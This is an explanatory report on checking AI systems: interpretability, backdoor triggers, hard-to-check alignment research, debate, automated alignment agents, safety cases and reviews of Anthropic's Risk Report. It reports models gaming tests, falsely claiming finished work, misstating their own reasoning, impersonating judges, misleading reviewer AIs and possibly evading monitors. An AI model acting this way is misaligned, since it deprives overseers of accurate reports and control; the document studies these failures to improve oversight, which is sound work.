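Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity instead of the text it produces. Each number in that activity is usually involved in many unrelated ideas, so reading the numbers one by one reveals little. A common method is to train a second network to re-express the activity as a combination of "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something people recognise, such as a place or a grammatical role.

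In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas, which led it to answer Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is much better evidence than finding a Texas feature somewhere in the network, because it shows that the model was using the feature to reach its answer.

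The same work found a case where the model gave a false explanation of how it had reached an answer. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another, then combined them to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. That method is valid and gives the right answer, but the model had not used it.

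These methods recover only part of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues say that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced parts of a small model with features, and the resulting model chose the same next word as the original in about half of cases. An earlier attempt on GPT-4, described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), lost so much information that the altered model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Later methods may recover more, but a partial account of a model cannot rule out dangerous tendencies in the part it leaves out.

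Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, object more generally to explaining one model with a simpler one. If the simpler model matched the original exactly, the original would not be a black box. Any real simplification leaves something out, and users may not know what. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have qualified experts check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes.

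That is a good argument against treating a simplified account as the whole truth, but a weaker one against using it to look for a specific fault. Anyone who discovered what the pneumonia network had learned about asthma would have known not to use the network to decide which patients to send home, even if they understood nothing else about it.

An experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) suggests that access to a model's internals helps people discover its hidden aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal settings and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. With only four teams, and with the training data offering extra clues, it is hard to tell how much interpretability contributed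 to the success.

### Two models that pass the same tests

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) argue that access to a model's structure is sometimes necessary. They prove that two models can perform identically on every test of their predictions when only one of them remains reliable in use.

Suppose a model gives each request x a score s(x) and approves the request if the score is positive. Let v be a feature of requests that equals 0 in every test case. A second model is the same except that its score is

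s′(x) = s(x) + W · v(x),

where W is a large number. During testing v is always 0, so the two models give every request the same score. Their accuracy, their calibration and anything else computed from the test results must then be the same too. If v equals 1 for some requests after the models go into use, the second model's scores for those requests jump by W and its decisions can change.

In a simulation with W = 8, the two models' predictions were identical during testing. Once v became active, one model was right 82% of the time and the other 41%. Someone who read the models' weights would have seen the difference from the start. The researchers therefore propose a "competence envelope", which is the range of conditions in which both a model's predictions are reliable and the way it weighs its inputs stays close to a reference.

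The theorem is correct, but it assumes that testers see only inputs, correct answers and the model's outputs, that v is never active in any of them, and that it becomes active later. If v marks products that give off gas, the plant can tell the models apart without looking inside them, by testing a few requests about such products. A further theorem covers features that vary only slightly during testing, where the models' overall scores also barely differ. But scoring the unusual cases separately could still expose the problem, just as 30 new requests would probably expose the plant's AI.

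The theorem makes precise the familiar point that a test gives no evidence about cases unlike any it contains. Testers need to examine the model's structure when they can't produce those cases themselves. The clearest example is a backdoor, where an attacker trains a model to misbehave when its input contains a secret phrase, which testers can't include because they don't know it. Shakhovska and colleagues also accept that a monitor can detect unusual inputs once the model is in use, because the monitor then has information that the theorem assumes is unavailable.

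Reading the structure is not enough to tell which model to trust, either. In the proof, the model that ignores v is the reliable one by construction. But if v marks products that give off gas, a safe model has to take it into account, and one that ignores it could cause an explosion. The paper measures how far a model has moved from a reference, so someone has to know that the reference is sound, which requires understanding relief valves as well as networks.

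The experiments also support structural checks less than the theorem might suggest. In one, the researchers planted a rare cue in the training data of a simple classifier that predicted which Telegram messages people would forward most. The share of an attacker's messages that it misjudged rose from 28% to 88%, while its accuracy on matching validation data improved from 73% to 89%. The measure of change in its structure rose with the attack from 0.10 to 0.18, but the paper's limit is 0.20, so the compromised model would still have passed the check.

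With a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the structural check failed to detect the attack. A trigger phrase worked 99% of the time once it was in a fifth of the training examples in one class. The results of the prediction tests barely changed. The researchers' measure of which words mattered to the model also barely changed, because they computed it on texts without the trigger. In a simple linear model the weight on v is visible whatever the input, but a large network may show no sign of a trigger until the trigger appears in its input. The researchers acknowledge this limit of their method, which makes their argument for examining structure much stronger for simple models than for the opaque ones that people most want to check.

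The theorem implies that when a company rents an AI and can't see inside it, no number of its own tests before use can rule out a hidden trigger. To guard against one, the company needs the developer or an independent auditor to examine the model, or it needs safeguards that work even if the model is compromised.

### Choosing a check

| Check | What it can establish | Main costs | Tasks it suits |
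|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | That a stated claim holds for every case in a model | Writing and reviewing the specification; computing | Mathematics, software, safety rules with exact conditions |
| Recalculating or testing the answer | That this answer is right, within the limits of the test | Expert time for each case | Engineering calculations, factual claims, ordinary code |
| Reading the chain of thought | That the AI gave a bad reason; a clean text shows less | Cheap with a second AI, but developers must avoid training the model to hide its reasons | Long tasks that need written working |
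| Interpretability | That a particular factor affected an answer | Specialists and access to the model's internals | Audits before release; investigating a suspected fault |

The best check for the plant may be one that doesn't depend on the AI's reasoning. The software block on settings above the vessel's limit is simple enough for engineers to specify and for an AI to verify formally. The proof would apply to every approval, whether the AI made a mistake or was responding to a hidden trigger. Someone would still have to enter the right limit for each vessel.

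That rule doesn't show whether a permitted setting suits a new product, so an engineer should recalculate the settings for new products. If the AI's chain of thought mentions the wrong product or a deadline, the engineer has a reason to check that setting immediately. If it mentions neither, the request should stay in the queue. The plant's staff probably can't do interpretability work, and they would do better to ask the AI's developer what an outside audit has found.

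## Tasks whose results nobody can reliably check

Engineers can check a valve setting by recalculating it, but there is no similar way to check an outside auditor's conclusion that an AI is safe to use. The same problem arises if the plant's manager asks the AI whether the plant could run safely with half as many engineers. The AI's report might be excellent or badly mistaken, and no calculation would show which. Experts who review it may overlook the same things the AI did, and years might pass before an accident exposed a mistake.

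*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, sorts tasks by how well people can judge the results. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have a clear test of success. Fuzzy tasks don't, though some are still easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for it. Hard-to-check tasks are fuzzy tasks on which expert judgement is systematically flawed.

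A developer can reduce random errors in experts' judgments by asking more experts and averaging their answers, but this doesn't remove errors the experts share. Their agreement then makes people more confident in the wrong answer. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light waves travelled through a medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

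### How safety research could mislead without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues focus mainly on alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. AI companies hope AI will do more and more of this work. In one version of the plan, human researchers and today's AI study the next model together and estimate the probability that it is scheming. If that probability looks low enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps assess its successor.

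A scheming AI could sabotage this research, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even without sabotage. The research could contain errors that nobody noticed, and the company would then deploy a dangerous model while believing it was safe.

Two judgements are especially hard to check. The first is what a test result implies about an AI's behaviour in the real world. A company can't safely give a possibly dangerous AI the chance to do serious damage, so researchers measure substitutes, such as honesty in a simulated conversation, and then judge how much the results mean. The second is how to combine many uncertain findings into a single estimate of risk.

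People also make mistakes in both, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find. The most important is that developers train AI to produce work that people approve of. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80. Training on the reviewers' feedback removes 90% of the errors they notice and none of the others, leaving 8 noticeable errors and 20 unnoticeable ones. The model now makes far fewer errors, but reviewers catch only 29% of them instead of 80%, and the same 20 get through. If the training also taught the model to make weak arguments sound better, more would get through.

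AI may also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an AI might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. A reviewer who knew to look could fix this in seconds. But models can pick up much subtler clues about who wrote a text, and a reviewer might never check for those.

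Many copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes in their work, because they share their training. Human researchers share biases too, but they have had different teachers and careers. AI can also produce far more research than people can, which pressures reviewers to read quickly and makes it harder to see which findings depend on each other.

The best arguments about a very advanced AI may use concepts that people can't follow. Nobody can follow all of the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis either, but proof-checking programs have confirmed every step. No such program can confirm that a set of honesty tests covers the situations that matter.

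In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. In AI safety research, however, an overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

The argument shows that this kind of failure is possible, but not how likely it is. Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that models already misrepresent their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are fairly easy to catch. Researchers could count these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, but there is no similar way to count errors that everyone misses.

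A company that expects hidden errors could also give AI-written research less weight. The main harm would then be wasted effort instead of false confidence. But to discount the research by the right amount, the company has to know how much of it would be wrong at the same time.

### Ten studies and one shared assumption

Suppose AI researchers carry out ten studies of a new model, and all ten suggest that it is safe. Each study had a 90% chance of a favourable result if the model is safe and 30% if it is not, so each result favours safety by 3 to 1. If the studies are independent, together they favour safety by 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1.

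Now suppose that all ten studies assume the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. There is a 10% chance that this is false, in which case every study would come out favourable whether or not the model is safe. The chances of ten favourable results are then

if the model is safe: 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.414

if it is unsafe: 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.100

The results now favour safety by only about 4 to 1. If the model seemed equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand, there is still a 19% chance that it is unsafe. This can be true even if none of the ten studies contains a mistake.

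More studies of the same kind would not help, as the table shows.

| Favourable studies | Odds of safety if independent | Odds with the shared assumption | Chance the model is unsafe, with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 29% |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 6.4 to 1 | 13% |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 | 19% |
| 20 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 2.1 to 1 | 32% |

After the fourth study, each further favourable result weakens the case for safety. Even a safe model should get an unfavourable result in about one study in ten, so a long run of only favourable results suggests that the studies could not have come out any other way. Nine favourable results and one unfavourable result would be much stronger evidence of safety, with odds of about 2,800 to 1, because in this example a false assumption never produces an unfavourable result.

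Testing the assumption would help much more. If researchers reduced the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the ten studies would favour safety by about 35 to 1, and the chance that the model is unsafe would fall below 3%.

In practice, nobody would know the 10% figure, and the company might not know that the studies shared an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues point out that studies in a group can depend on each other even when no two of them seem related. The dependence can also appear suddenly, when a new model gains an ability that all the earlier studies had ruled out. The company could ask an AI to pick a few key studies, which would be easier to combine, but it would then rely on the AI's judgement about which ones matter.

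### Training on tasks that people can check

One proposed remedy is to train AI on tasks that people can check and rely on its skill carrying over to tasks that they can't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Both tasks seem to require understanding why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests are poor measures of honesty, the AI may learn only to predict their results. And if people can't judge the experiments it designs, they can't tell whether the skill has carried over.

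How well a model's skills carry over from one task to another seems to depend on how the tasks differ. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that most ways of training a model on easy problems also helped with harder problems of the same form. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, the benefit was almost zero or even negative, though a specially designed two-stage training method did transfer. Researchers disagree even about how much easy problems help with harder ones of the same form. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes some earlier work in which easy examples were almost as useful as hard ones, and other work in which they gave minimal gains.

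Another way to study the problem is to have a weak model train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for an AI whose work they can't fully judge. Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered, which is

(strong model's score − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score).

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when researchers train it on correct answers. Suppose the weak model scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%. If the strong model reaches 75% after learning from the weak one, it has recovered three quarters of the gap.

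In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to do this. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

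The 0.97 probably overstates the agents' success, because they could submit unlimited attempts and see the score for each. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but another representative method worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it raised the score by half a point, which could have been due to chance. The researchers suspect they had not drawn out the model's own knowledge well enough.

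The agents also found shortcuts that the researchers had not predicted. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. In coding, they ran the programs to see which worked, which made the weak model's teaching unnecessary. In some cases they worked out the correct answer to a test question by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues could detect these shortcuts because they had the correct answers. Nobody has the correct answers for a hard-to-check task, so people could mistake a shortcut for a real advance.

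Correlated evidence makes this remedy harder to assess. An AI's success on ten kinds of checkable task may give little more reason to trust it on an uncheckable task than success on one kind would, if all ten reward the same thing, such as giving the answer that experts expect.

### Debate and other help for human judges

The other remedy is scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. Many versions break a hard question into easier ones. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for different answers and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. Each debater has a reason to point out flaws in the other's case, so the judge can concentrate on the disputed points. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than true ones.

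The largest recent experiment with human judges gives debate modest support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. Each person in the main debate condition chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for an answer that might be right or wrong, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

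Debate evidently corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. This is still far too low for approving valve settings, although people who know the field would presumably do better.

A debater can also win votes without a better argument. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only tricks that swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect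 might be smaller in a typical debate. However, an AI trained to win might find stronger tricks.

Hearing from a critic helps AI judges in some conditions but not others. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three pairs, adding the critic reduced the share of incorrect answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. The other two pairs showed no benefit. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a correct answer, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a company might get most of it from a single independent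 critique.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers test whether the critic is better than the judge before relying on debate. That is sensible advice for programming, but on a hard-to-check task the developer would need to know the right answers to run the test.

Debate may be more useful for training an AI than for judging its finished work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, using as the judge the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not have the correct answers. When the model was rewarded only for convincing the judge, it learned to trick the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or another participant, and its accuracy was falling while its rewards rose.

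Adding a critic that earned rewards when the judge rejected a solution largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of a small gap. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. On a hard-to-check task, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

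The method needed careful adjustment. Without a length limit, the critic won nearly every time by writing more. It also learned to attack correct solutions, even when instructed to confirm them, because attacking earned rewards. Kenton and colleagues think training by debate will probably lead debaters to trick the judge unless developers restrict them. They also warn that persuasive but wrong arguments may be much harder to spot outside mathematics.

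Correlated evidence is a problem for debate even if every judge is excellent. Suppose the company holds a debate about each of the ten safety studies, and the judges correctly conclude that all ten were well conducted. If nobody debates the shared assumption, the company may still multiply the results and arrive at 59,000 to 1. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods cannot satisfactorily recombine the answers when each is a probability and the uncertainties depend on one another.

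Using more AI judges does not necessarily help, because they make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were substantially more alike when the models were accurate or came from the same developer. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three AI judges was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Even a different kind of AI judge may add little. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one model designed specifically for making decisions.

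Discussion among AI judges can make their answers worse. In panels of seven copies of the same model, Carro and colleagues found that judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time, but an incorrect one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and an incorrect one 27.8% of the time. Variety among the judges therefore seems more valuable than having more of them. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models consistently make the same error, comparing their answers reveals no contradiction.

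### Judging the process as well as the output

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, is more optimistic. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. A reader can judge a string theory textbook by working through its claims, or by considering its authors' reputations and the review it went through. Most people who rely on the book do some of both. Similarly, a company that can't fully judge an AI's research can study the AI itself, including how its behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't.

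For example, researchers might be able to check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They could train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. The result would be evidence of how an AI trained on level 2 would do on level 3. They could also look inside the network for signs of deception. This evidence could show that the AI was making an honest attempt, though not that a particular answer was right.

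Carlsmith also thinks that much of alignment research is easier to judge than Bowkis and colleagues' argument might suggest. He divides research into three types:

- Some research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model gives in to flattery or pressure.
- Normal science involves interpreting experiments, but further experiments can test the interpretation. He puts mathematics in this group too.
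- Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, offers no such test before people have to act on it. They can only think and argue about it.

People have a good record of judging normal science but a much weaker one of judging conceptual research. Carlsmith therefore proposes automating empirical work first and using it to improve methods of judging conceptual research. AI researchers could run thousands of debates on questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judges don't. They could also withhold recent string theory results from an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach the same results. Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar experiments on completed research projects.

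This is a practical way to make progress, and AI companies have a strong commercial reason to help, because they also need to evaluate AI's work in many other fields. But people still have to judge whether success on questions with known answers will carry over to questions without them. If the known questions all differ from the unknown ones in the same way, a thousand successful debates could rest on the same false assumption. Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, since somebody has to fit the empirical results together. His argument about studying an AI's behaviour also depends on preventing or detecting scheming, because a scheming AI could behave well only on the tasks that people can check.

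### What Anthropic's automated researchers achieved

In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested automated research on problems with measurable results. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, leaking private information and hiding uncertainty. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the behaviour out of a small model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and saw its score on three to five benchmarks. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

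The agents produced 1,601 methods. For every behaviour, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to larger models, up to 4.7 times the size, and mostly persisted when another AI, acting as an auditor, invented new situations to provoke the bad behaviour. However, in two comparisons on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the agents closed only between 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

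The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with AI safety experience, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents had an advantage because they could learn from about 150 scored attempts, while the people could not revise their ideas. But giving new agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results, which suggests that people added little to the search once they had chosen what to measure.

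The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%), mostly because an agent had retrained the same model hoping to get a better score by chance. Eight involved attempts to mislead the AI that reviewed proposals. None of the cheating produced a method that the researchers reported as a success, but Chen and colleagues say the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

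In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. That result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But the audit is a weaker test than the unseen benchmarks, because Sonnet 5 was working to raise the model's score on that same audit.

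These results do not contradict Bowkis and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems where a benchmark determines whether a method works, and say their findings may not apply to research that is hard to check. Success on an unseen benchmark for deception is good evidence about similar cases of deception, but much weaker evidence about a kind of bad behaviour that nobody has thought to test for. Even for known behaviours, the agents needed several benchmarks, because methods they developed using only one did not carry over.

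The study's checks could also miss side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general abilities, including how well it followed instructions. Yet scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by between 9.5 and 12 percentage points in five of them. The methods passed because the test was too small to reliably detect a fall of less than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers found the decline because they measured this ability and looked at the individual scores. If the methods had damaged an ability that nobody measured, the published results would have looked the same.

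The audits also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because Claude models proposed the methods, reviewed the code, acted as the auditor and judged the results. If they all overlooked the same kind of deception, every stage could appear successful. An audit by people, or by models from another developer, would be more informative than repeating the same tests.

Automated research of this kind could be very useful in helping the plant fix a known fault, such as approving changes because a note says they are urgent. Researchers could build several tests for the fault, keep one hidden from the agents and let them search for a fix. But an AI's success in removing that fault would be little evidence of whether the plant can run with half as many engineers.

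## Safety cases and keeping them valid for years

To decide whether the AI may approve changes without an engineer, the plant's managers have to combine test results, software checks and expert judgement. They can do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies that run hazardous sites already write similar documents. In Britain, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 require operators of the most dangerous chemical sites to review their safety reports at least every five years. Five years would be far too long between reviews of an AI that its developer may replace within months.

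### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim precise enough to be proved wrong. "The AI is safe" is too vague because it leaves out the task, version and period. A plant's managers might instead claim that version 4 of their AI will wrongly approve no more than 0.5% of relief-valve requests for the plant's 12 current products until the end of the year. That limit is half the 1% error rate at which they would break even if a mistake loses 99 times what a success gains.

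The argument derives this claim, and the plant's safety more broadly, from narrower claims. Each has its own evidence and its own doubts.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides only requests about the 12 products | Software reads the production schedule and sends all other requests to an engineer | Someone changes a recipe but keeps the product's name |
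| It wrongly approves no more than 0.5% of those requests | Engineers rechecked 1,500 random requests and found one dangerous approval | The engineers and the AI used the same out-of-date data |
| No setting above a vessel's limit can take effect | A formal proof about the software that blocks such settings | The vessel has corroded since someone entered its limit |
| The AI cannot reset a valve itself | Only technicians can reach the valves | Technicians follow any work order the AI writes |

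A critic can defeat a claim by showing that it is false, for instance by finding 50 dangerous approvals in the next 1,000 requests. A critic can also show that the evidence doesn't support it. If the engineers used the same out-of-date data as the AI, the second claim might still be true, but their recheck would no longer be a good reason to believe it.

Bloomfield and Rushby have developed a stricter version of the method, called Assurance 2.0. A case may use only a few kinds of step, such as making a vague claim precise, dividing a claim into parts, or replacing a claim about one thing with a claim about another. Each step needs its own justification. For example, if engineers tested the AI in March and the plant uses it in June, the managers need a reason to think it is still the same program.

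Assurance 2.0 also separates a measurement from the conclusion drawn from it. The engineers measured one dangerous approval in 1,500 requests. To conclude that the error rate is below 0.5%, they also need to know that the sample was random and that they would have noticed other errors. The author then asks how much better the evidence fits the claim than its opposite. Finding exactly one error in 1,500 requests is about 80 times as likely if the true rate is 0.1% as if it is 0.5%. A year without an explosion is nearly equally likely at both rates, so it adds very little support for the claim.

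The aim is a safety case that no credible new information would overturn. The people preparing it look for doubts, and for each one they show that it is mistaken, change the system or the claim, or record it as a risk that someone has agreed to accept. This is a very high standard for an opaque AI, because nobody can list all the ways it might fail. The plant's managers could come much closer to meeting this standard for the software block than for the AI's judgement, so they should base as much of the argument as they can on the block.

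A safety case does little good if the people writing it already assume the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for its safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the case as a paperwork exercise. He concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk.

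### Simpler checks around the AI

Engineers can make a system dependable by preventing faults, or by detecting and correcting them before they do harm. Bloomfield and Rushby don't expect to prevent faults in an AI that nobody fully understands, so they rely on the simpler systems around it. These "guards" check the AI's outputs while it runs and can overrule it, so the safety case can rest mainly on them. Engineers developed similar methods years ago for using off-the-shelf software of uncertain quality in critical systems.

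One of the plant's two guards blocks settings above a vessel's limit, and the other diverts requests about unfamiliar products. Both are simple because the information they need is already in the plant's records. Guarding a self-driving car is harder because the guard needs the positions of other vehicles, and detecting them usually requires AI. For such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several different systems, restricting them to narrow operating conditions, and guarding the guards themselves with simpler systems.

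A guard also needs a safe action to take when it finds a problem. A failed train can stop, but when the guard at the plant blocks a change, the old setting stays in place. That is usually safe, but it could be disastrous if the plant has just switched to a product that gives off gas. The second guard should therefore also keep the plant from starting a new product until an engineer has approved the valve settings.

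Two layers of protection are much less effective if the same mistake can defeat both. Suppose an AI errs once in 10,000 requests and a block misses 1% of those errors. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the error, one error per million requests gets through. But suppose 5% of the AI's errors come from a wrong entry in the vessel database, and the block reads the same database and misses all of them. If it still misses 1% of the other errors, the rate rises to about six per million. About five of those six come from the shared database, so the plant would gain more from checking it than from improving either program.

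Some accidents happen even though every part works as designed. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many of these to engineers drawing the system boundary too narrowly, and they list the Horizon scandal as an example of a system failure. At the plant, the AI could approve a setting that is right for the product on the form, the block could correctly let it through, and a technician could then reset the valve an hour before the shift supervisor switches products. A safety case that covers only the software would miss this sequence of events.

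### Anthropic's argument and METR's review

AI developers have begun to publish arguments of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. One section presents eight claims about a model that tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from such tampering as low.

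Much of the argument depends on the first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, by which Anthropic means the ability to deliberately get around the methods it uses to watch them. Several later claims treat the absence of observed serious misconduct as evidence that there is none, which works only if a model couldn't hide it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, meaning that it has aims its developers did not intend. Finding nothing in testing lowers that chance to 1.1% if testing would reveal the misalignment 90% of the time, but only to 7.2% if testing would reveal it 30% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

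METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, reviewed this part of the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or Anthropic's efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

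The review was fairly light, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. The criticism is therefore more credible than it might be from a reviewer who risked nothing by criticizing, though a deeper investigation could have been either more or less critical.

METR had agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not its argument before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample and for counting one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do such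 research in key domains.

If a safety case reaches a correct conclusion through a weak argument, the people who have to keep using the system can't tell when that conclusion will stop being true. A model may be safe because it can't do serious damage, because it wouldn't try, or because something would stop it. If the safety case relies on the first reason, each improvement in the model weakens it.

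### When limited ability stops being a reason

If AI ability keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues found for time horizons on software tasks, and a dangerous action requires k times the ability a model now has, the safety margin lasts

3.6 × log₂ k months.

A fourfold margin lasts about seven months and a tenfold margin about a year. This calculation is crude, because a time horizon does not measure how dangerous a model is, and some harmful actions may need an ability that grows at a different rate. But it shows why even a large margin can be short-lived. METR published its review of the misalignment argument on 20 October, more than three months after the date the argument covered. Nearly one doubling time had passed by then.

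Tests can also become too easy to show a model's limits, even when it still has them. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities because it did not have enough hard tasks ready. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on other evidence, including poor choices the model made in an open-ended research task.

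Later assessments were less reassuring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's own rating of the risk from misalignment also rose, from "very low, but not fully negligible" for its models in summer 2025 (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025) to "low" by August 2026.

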